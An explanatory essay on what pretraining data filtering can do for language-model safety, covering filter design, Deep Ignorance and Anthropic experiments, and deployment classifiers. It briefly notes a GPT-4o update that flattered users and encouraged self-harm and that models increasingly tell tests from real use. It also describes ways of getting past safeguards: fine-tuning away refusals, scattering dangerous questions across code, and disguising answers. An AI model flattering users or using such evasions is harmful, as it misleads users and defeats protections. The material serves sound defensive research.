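# What training-data filtering can and cannot contribute to language-model safety

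## What data filtering is and where it sits among safeguards

Data filtering removes text from a language model's training set when a rule or classifier marks it as unwanted. A model gets most of its knowledge of the world from its training text, so a developer who removes the documents on some subject can expect the model to know less about it. Filtering for safety targets material that could make the model harmful, such as abusive language, sexual content or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Data filtering is one part of dataset curation, which covers all deliberate choices about training data, including rewriting documents, adding new ones and giving some sources more weight than others.

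### From raw text to public use

Building a model starts with collecting raw text, mostly from the web, and cleaning it. Filtering is part of this step and determines which documents the model can learn from. During the next step, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text that remains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer controls the mixture of sources and the amount of computing, but cannot choose fact by fact what the model retains. The expense of pretraining also makes a filter hard to revise because, as Clifford observed in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a developer can filter a dataset only before training on it.

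Annealing, also called midtraining, is a short late stage of pretraining on selected high-quality data, which developers can use to strengthen particular subjects. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to test filtering. They used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then annealed on another 50 billion tokens, about 30% of which came from academic and reference material. A mixture with that much science can reintroduce what a filter removed from the web text, so the annealing data needs filtering too.

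Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. It uses supervised examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers use this stage to shape the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Post-training also adds new data that a filter on the pretraining corpus does not cover.

Once the model is part of a product, the developer can put other software around it. A deployment classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, can block a harmful exchange regardless of what the underlying model has learned, and account rules can limit who gets access. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke failures) inform the decision to release the model or add safeguards, but they don't change the model itself. Their results have become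 harder to trust because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Outside the company, some laws require safety plans or incident reports, and controls in the physical world, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can stop an attack that every safeguard on the model has missed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards against biological misuse by function. It places data filtering under "capability limitation", together with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a model after training. Refusal training falls under behavioural alignment, and the remaining groups cover detection, access control and support for defences elsewhere in society. The Forum lists two limits of filtering. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, and a model may infer something dangerous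 from a combination of harmless texts. Filtering also has a practical limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that data curation requires access to the training pipeline. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can add a classifier but cannot change the data the model learned from.

### How a filter works

A filter scores each document by how likely it is to belong to the unwanted category. The developer sets a threshold, removes the documents that score above it, and decides what, if anything, to replace them with.

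The score can be crude. O'Brien and colleagues began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from biology papers, and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Matching strings takes little compute, and it cleared about 92% of the web documents without further review. In the fuller version of their pipeline, a trained classifier then gave each flagged document a probability of containing the unwanted knowledge. This two-stage filter removed about 5% of the annealing documents when the classifier's threshold was 0.0105, compared with about 2% when it was 0.5. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. Without that step, a filtered model might do badly on biology because it had seen less science of any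 kind.

This pipeline keeps or drops whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so a document filter discards the harmless text too. The alternative is to filter individual tokens.

Recall and precision measure a filter's errors. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Suppose 1% of a corpus of 100 million documents is unwanted, and a filter has 98% recall and 44% precision. The filter would remove 980,000 of the 1 million unwanted documents and miss 20,000. It would also remove about 1.25 million documents that should have been kept.

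| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1 million |
| Harmless documents | about 1.25 million | about 97.75 million | 99 million |

The filter misses only one target in fifty, but that still leaves 20,000 in the corpus, and more than half of the documents it removes are harmless. A higher threshold would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more targets. At 70% recall and 90% precision, which are also hypothetical figures, the filter would remove only about 78,000 harmless documents but leave 300,000 targets. A better classifier can improve both figures, but with any given classifier the developer has to decide which error is worse.

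The figures of 98% recall and 44% precision are sometimes attributed to the wrong filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the "hazardous biology classifier" of O'Brien and colleagues, who in fact report them for the keyword blocklist that runs before the trained classifier. They also come from a test set in which about 36% of the documents were targets, and precision falls when targets are rarer. On the actual web corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents. If 1% of that corpus were targets and the blocklist still caught 98% of them, its precision would be about 12%, and it would remove about 7.4 million harmless documents from every 100 million. This estimate is rough because the 1% is an assumption, but it shows why a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test set were targets.

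### What a filter acts on

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware but declines every request for it has the capability without the propensity. Filtering out technical knowledge affects capability, while refusal training mainly affects propensity. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering is better suited to capabilities because precise facts come from a small subset of documents that a developer can find and remove, whereas a toxic manner or a willingness to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge.

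How much data filtering helps depends on the type of harm. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Misalignment is a model's propensity to act against human intentions or values. Accidents are harms that nobody intended and that no such propensity explains, as when a model confidently gives the wrong dose of a drug. Removing dangerous knowledge most directly addresses misuse, where a person already has the intent and wants the know-how. It might limit the damage a misaligned model could do, but it would not make the model less misaligned. It offers little protection against accidents and could even do harm, because a model that knows less toxicology is less able to warn somebody about a poison.

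How much data filtering matters also depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a service that the developer can monitor and update. The developer loses several safeguards once users can download a model. Clifford notes that users can often switch off input and output filters by changing a few lines of code, and cites a study that undid the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200. A gap that filtering leaves in the model's knowledge, by contrast, is present in every copy, and anyone who wants to fill it has to find and supply suitable text.

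Open-weight and closed models differ less than their names suggest. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset), and anyone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards as easily as an open model's. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in ability.

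### Measuring what a model does not know

Most experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge need a way to check that the knowledge is gone. A common choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Their paper describes 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,670, roughly 1,270 of them on biology.

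WMDP's questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing questions about how to make a weapon would itself help an attacker. One biology question, for example, is about what makes it difficult to produce a genetic system for large viruses. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that misuse would require. They do not conclude that a model with a high score has that knowledge, because it may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

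Even low scores may not reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, well above chance. Three language models all correctly answered the same 32% of the questions when shown only the answer options. The researchers' own unfiltered model scored 73% on these guessable questions and 43% on the rest. They therefore also tested their models on the remaining 868 questions, and on a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately so that it cannot compare the options.

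A multiple-choice proxy has deeper limits that cleaning up the questions does not remove. It tests recall of facts, but biological work also takes planning, troubleshooting and bench skills. It measures what the model has stored, which may differ from what it can do with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues also drew their filter's blocklist from a collection of papers that includes the ones behind the WMDP questions. A low score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed what WMDP covers, but weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge that neither the blocklist nor WMDP includes.

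### From profanity to pathogens

The early filters removed material unrelated to weapons. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining used simple rules that dropped pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a more elaborate filter for an image generator. The company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and set the threshold to favour recall, because it reasoned that a model can learn something new later more easily than it can forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. It also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the remaining captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, which OpenAI corrected by giving some of the remaining images more weight. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators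 still produced some unsafe pictures after training on data in which the filter had found no unsafe images, and that later fine-tuning on exclusively safe data raised the rate.

Dangerous knowledge became a target of filtering later. In 2024, Li and colleagues still described removing it from pretraining data as a proposal. By January 2026, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most frontier laboratories used basic data filtering as part of their safety work. However, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers mentioned filtering for harmful content but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed, or how they evaluated the result. Practice also remains uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data but defers detection tailored to individual harms to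 future training runs.

Beam's developers combined their filter with safety-focused post-training, and a commercial model will usually also have a deployment classifier and some outside oversight. Developers and regulators therefore need to know how much risk a filter removes when the other safeguards are already in place, and how much useful knowledge the model loses. Comparing a filtered model with a wholly unprotected one is a poor guide to their decision.

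## The case for filtering as a base layer in open-weight models

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards of a closed model. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, therefore argues for starting with the training data, so that the model never learns dangerous knowledge. Refusal training and input filters leave that knowledge in the model, where anyone who removes them can get it. On the blog of EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of bomb-making: a model ignorant of the subject could offer little help with it, even if it never refused a request. They call filtering the first step and expect developers to add other safeguards.

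*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why other safeguards fail once a model's weights are released. Users can switch off deployment classifiers and fine-tune away refusals, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer also cannot monitor use, ban an account or withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw a faulty version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way. That model is downloaded over 3 million times a month from one platform alone.

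Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, including filtering, so the most a developer can do is make harmful fine-tuning onerous. The case for filtering therefore rests on its tamper resistance, meaning how well it survives changes to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked safeguards added in post-training, even the best failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* quotes an explanation from earlier research that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning can revive them. If that is right, keeping the knowledge out of the model should work better than covering it up.

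### The experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models that differed only in their data, so they could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the researchers used some documents twice to reach the same total for the filtered models. Few academic groups can afford this design. A single training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the compute contract for all the runs cost $476,000.

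The filter's keyword blocklist includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells" as well as the names of particular viruses and cell lines. A classifier then reviews the documents that the blocklist flags. Its expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and the researchers worried that it would not recognise the same knowledge in another form. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and label about 75,000 flagged web documents.

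The paper's main comparisons use two versions of the filter. The "strong filter", the cruder of the two, uses only the blocklist and discards every flagged document, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats pretraining data the same way but sends flagged annealing documents to the classifier, so it removes only 4.96% of annealing documents.

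Neither version takes much compute. Running both stages on all the data, the most compute-intensive arrangement the researchers tried, added 0.83% to training compute. About half of that was used to generate the rewritten papers, a step that a developer would need to do only once.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. On the original test, the filtered models scored 40% and 41%, less than the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. On the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the model with the strong filter scored 49%, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who relied on the original test could mistake skill at taking tests for knowledge that the filter had missed.

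The table therefore gives scores on the two repaired versions of the test. It also covers general ability. The last column averages MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Training data | WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
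| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored nine to ten points above chance and the unfiltered model scored 18 points above, so the filter removed no more than about half of the measured advantage. Some of what remained may be test-taking skill, since a model that sees all four options can compare them. The multiple-choice scores could also overstate the filter's effect, because a filtered model might score badly only because it lacked practice with the format. To test this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, screened with the blocklist. Both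 gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The unfiltered model was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached about 50% on the original WMDP biology questions and spent the rest of their budget comparing filters. On the version without guessable questions, their unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, scored 65%. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a small model. A filter would have to keep more knowledge out of a stronger model, which might also infer more of it from the remaining text.

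Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the overall average by half a point. The weak filter's apparent improvement to the average is probably noise, because almost all of it comes from one reading test, on which the unfiltered model scored 47% in this comparison and 52% elsewhere in the paper. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the training documents had so little effect, and came to see removing too little as a more common problem than removing too much.

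The researchers' tests support that view for general knowledge, but less clearly for biology. They tested knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP. A vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss of knowledge in those two excluded fields.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

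The main alternative to filtering in these experiments was circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of a dangerous subject. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons to several layers, using examples of harmless and dangerous text. Training keeps the activations for harmless text close to what they were, but pushes those for dangerous text to be orthogonal to the originals. This means driving the dot product of the new and original activations towards zero, so that later layers receive a scrambled signal. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to draw out the unwanted behaviour and teaches the model to resist.

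Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering produced slightly lower scores on the version with separately rated answers. When an attacker could change only the prompt, circuit breaking held up better against prompts containing 16 example questions with answers, and filtering did better on average against an optimised string of characters placed before the question.

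The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the models with circuit breaking. The researchers trained each model twice through the collection of 24,453 papers that includes the sources of the WMDP questions, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The longest attack in the earlier studies that the paper lists ran for 3,000 steps. Each of the new attacks took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Every model's WMDP score rose, but the models with circuit breaking returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small amount of this training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end.

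O'Brien and colleagues count a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores below the unfiltered baseline after an attack, so a safeguard can pass even if the model has regained some of the filtered knowledge. They call the result resistance rather than robustness, and hope it is enough against people who have little suitable data.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gives stronger evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. An attacker could therefore undo circuit breaking without any dangerous text, and a company could undo it by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

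In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether their main attack was too easy to resist. An attacker might do better with the text that the filter had removed, so they fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that their classifier had scored as most dangerous. These documents raised WMDP scores less than the same number of tokens from the scientific papers used in the main attack. The main attack was therefore demanding, although the researchers expect that an attacker with all the removed text would do better than their sample suggests.

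The researchers also found that the filtered models were vulnerable to an attack in which someone who holds the weights alters a model's activations directly while it runs, without retraining it. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it works through a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions, not by uncovering hidden biology knowledge.

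*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also found that filtering withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning applied after pretraining, using medical knowledge as the target. Glarou and Jaggi then improved on filtering by alternating ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at a task, to suppress medical knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's ability to predict such text. The model had 1 billion parameters, and medicine is a much broader target than weapons-related biology, but the result suggests that pretraining is a good stage at which to intervene and that developers can do more there than delete documents.

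It is less clear whether resistance on this scale would stop a real attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain. They cite as evidence the WMDP datasets and questions, which cost over $200,000 to make. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

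### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt.

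Circuit breaking helped because it acts whenever the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against worked examples and direct changes to the activations. However, it kept the weakness of circuit breaking, and none of the defences tested worked when the researchers first fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract. That is a serious gap for open-weight models, since one person can easily do both.

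The researchers' partial answer is that if the dangerous text is easy to find, a person could read it without the model, so the model adds limited help. This is persuasive when a single abstract settles the question, but less so when a project requires somebody to find, compare and apply many papers, because a model that reads well could save a novice a lot of work. A filtered model's ignorance of the subject might still be a handicap in such a project. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

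The same property could be useful in a closed model, because the developer could filter the knowledge out and keep it in a separate database that the model can search only in trusted users' sessions. A vaccine researcher would then get help that an anonymous user would not. The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce this distinction.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers in two ways and added both versions to the annealing data. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The example in the instructions was a cone-shaped, budding bacterium called "Bacillus anthraxy". The other replaced the dangerous content with garbled high-school cell biology.

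Neither set of false documents convincingly improved on filtering alone. The documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but they often raised the models' scores on other measures. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. They also think rewriting each document separately produced errors that did not form a coherent false belief.

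### Which harms a filter suits

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on one scientific subject. Casper and colleagues compare it with other studies, including an experiment by Anthropic, and conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes an entire domain of science or engineering. Filtering does not seem to do this for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, or for niche scientific topics. They leave open whether it works where harmful and useful abilities are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their summary is not an independent check on it.

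Some of the evidence on propensities comes from an experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They sent both models 250 harmful requests and had a language model grade each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully and competently it complied.

| Attack | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
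|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of harmful replies in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful replies | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model behaved better when it was not under attack, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that put examples in the prompt and no more resistant to fine-tuning. The team that trained these models had suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may be true of propensities but doubt that it applies to technical facts. An attacker can demonstrate a willingness to comply in a few examples, but needs much more text to supply the facts for a difficult procedure. Both models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

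Niche topics matter most for models trained on genetic or protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering has been the preferred safeguard for these models. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested exclusions of this kind against malicious fine-tuning and found them limited as a security measure. One plausible reason is that a model trained on closely related sequences can learn a narrow set of excluded ones with little fine-tuning.

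Casper and colleagues report that the filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They infer that success may depend on implementation details, but developers publish too little about how much data they remove for anyone to tell which details matter. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten open-weight model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six of the developers mentioned curating data for safety, but some did so in only a sentence or two, and some of those passages were about later training stages rather than pretraining. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering.

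## The case that filtering adds little to closed frontier models

The developer of a closed model keeps safeguards that it would lose by releasing the weights, so filtering adds less protection. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, argued in a 2026 post on X that filtering was a poor fit for the company's protection against chemical and biological weapons.

Wei accepted that filtering has an advantage other safeguards lack. If a model knows little about a dangerous subject, stolen weights and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block) are less of a threat. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models' abilities in those areas changed little. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing a very wide range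 of biology and chemistry text. Wei was not convinced that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to science.

Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more research with search engines and other tools, because a model can look up facts missing from its training data. Anthropic tried to filter this kind of material too, but this did not give it enough assurance against misuse. Wei preferred the company's deployment classifiers, which staff can adapt to different threats and retrain when attackers find a new method.

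The argument covers only chemical and biological weapons. Wei did not rule out filtering out material on subjects with few beneficial uses, or papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent an untrustworthy model from doing damage. Wei helped lead the work on Anthropic's newer classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes, and so knows this alternative to filtering well but is not a neutral judge of it. The post gives no measurements, though Anthropic had published some in August 2025.

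### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had marked as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both datasets had the same number of documents.

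The researchers first compared several ways of recognising harmful text:

- The cheapest searched each document for names on a list of dangerous items.
- A simple statistical classifier, fastText, scored single words and pairs of adjacent words.
- A method known as holdout loss used two language models, one of them specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialist predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful.
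- A "constitutional" classifier applied a written description of what counts as harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to do this, and separately gave the description to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its prompt.

They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of the model without refusal training produced the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version produced the harmless ones by answering harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

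Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small classifier and also tried adding either the list of names or the prompted classifier as a second step. The ranking from the synthetic test did not hold. The small classifier alone lowered the trained model's WMDP score, and adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier produced a score slightly above the unfiltered model's.

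Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A direct answer to an exam question is probably easier to classify than a long web page that mentions a dangerous detail in passing. They also suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle to convey in a short prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. A high score on synthetic documents did not reliably predict how well a filter would work, and measuring that required training a model.

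The filter they chose reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure accuracy relative to the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The drop is small but probably real. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors and the two scores are independent, the drop is about five times its standard error, and the relative reduction is probably between 22% and 44%. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code or prose, although the mathematics results were noisy. They chose the filter after comparing several filters and thresholds on the same tests, which may make it look better than it is.

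The result is harder to apply to a frontier model. If we assume that each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Filtering therefore removed about a third of a small amount of knowledge from what Chen and colleagues call a medium-sized model. The experiment doesn't show that the same filter would remove a third of what a much stronger model knows, or that losing a third would stop such a model from helping somebody make a weapon. The researchers also didn't test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost ability.

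Chen and colleagues concluded that a filter can effectively separate harmful from harmless data. O'Brien welcomed their findings and wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that they were similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Wei described the effects of narrow filtering as small, which is compatible with the same figures. Removing a third of the measured knowledge with no visible downside is a promising research result, but a company that needs to be confident its model cannot help a novice build a weapon would want far more.

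### What Anthropic discloses about its models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model needed them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The protections apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. It does not specify what the classifiers looked for, which could have been dangerous knowledge or just low-quality text. One commenter on Wei's post asserted that Anthropic had applied some CBRN filtering to Opus 4 to try to keep it below the threshold, but the system card neither confirms this nor rules it out.

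Later disclosures are no more specific. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) uses nearly the same words for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in September or October 2026. Anthropic describes its other safeguards in much more detail. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) bases the argument that Opus 4 is adequately protected on refusal training, real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, vetting of trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, monitoring of black markets and rapid repair of weaknesses. It does not include pretraining filters among them, so Anthropic's public safety argument does not depend on such filters, though the company may still use them.

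OpenAI has disclosed more. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), it said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of its open-weight model's training data by reusing CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model. So at least one other leading developer thought such a filter worth applying to a closed model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk.

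### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. Their developers write a "constitution" that describes prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses close to the prohibited ones. A language model then generates example conversations of each type, and the developers train the classifiers on them. A developer can therefore respond to a new threat by changing the constitution and generating new examples (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

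In Anthropic's tests, the first version of its classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because it expects a novice to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four managed all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours.

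Anthropic's safeguards report also supports Wei's point about updates. In one test, the company generated variations on known attacks and trained a classifier on them, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one or two hours to evaluate, although deploying it could take days. The update also made things worse for legitimate users, since false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

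Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a dangerous question across harmless-looking text, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs missed some of these attacks because each checked only half of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the question.

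To reduce compute, a lightweight classifier then screened all traffic and passed suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own activations. The probe and the separate classifier make partly different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

Testers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would provide.

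| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

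The fall in compute is large, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer systems by security. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found about 1.75 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. Nobody in the testing programme found an attack that got either the final system or the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

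Automated attacks have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built an automated attacker and tested it on three generations of its production biology classifiers, using eight questions it had also given to human testers. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human programme. Anthropic can use the system to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But a capable attacker could build one too, so the many hours that human testers needed are no longer a good measure of how hard the classifiers are to defeat.

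### Is filtering redundant?

Wei's point about tools leads to a stronger argument. Suppose filtering works perfectly, so that a model has learned nothing dangerous, has lost no useful knowledge and resists every attempt to teach it the missing material. If it can search the web, it may still find dangerous information and explain it to a user. The developer therefore needs another safeguard, such as a deployment classifier or refusal training. If that safeguard can stop the model from using knowledge it has looked up, it can also stop the model from using knowledge it learned in training, so the filter adds nothing.

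This argument shows that a developer cannot rely on filtering alone for a model with access to search, but not that filtering is useless. It assumes that the other safeguard is always present and always works, and that looked-up and remembered knowledge are equally easy to block. A monitor can inspect a search's queries and retrieved pages, but a model can recall a fact without leaving any such trail. A filter that forces a model to search could therefore make misuse easier to detect.

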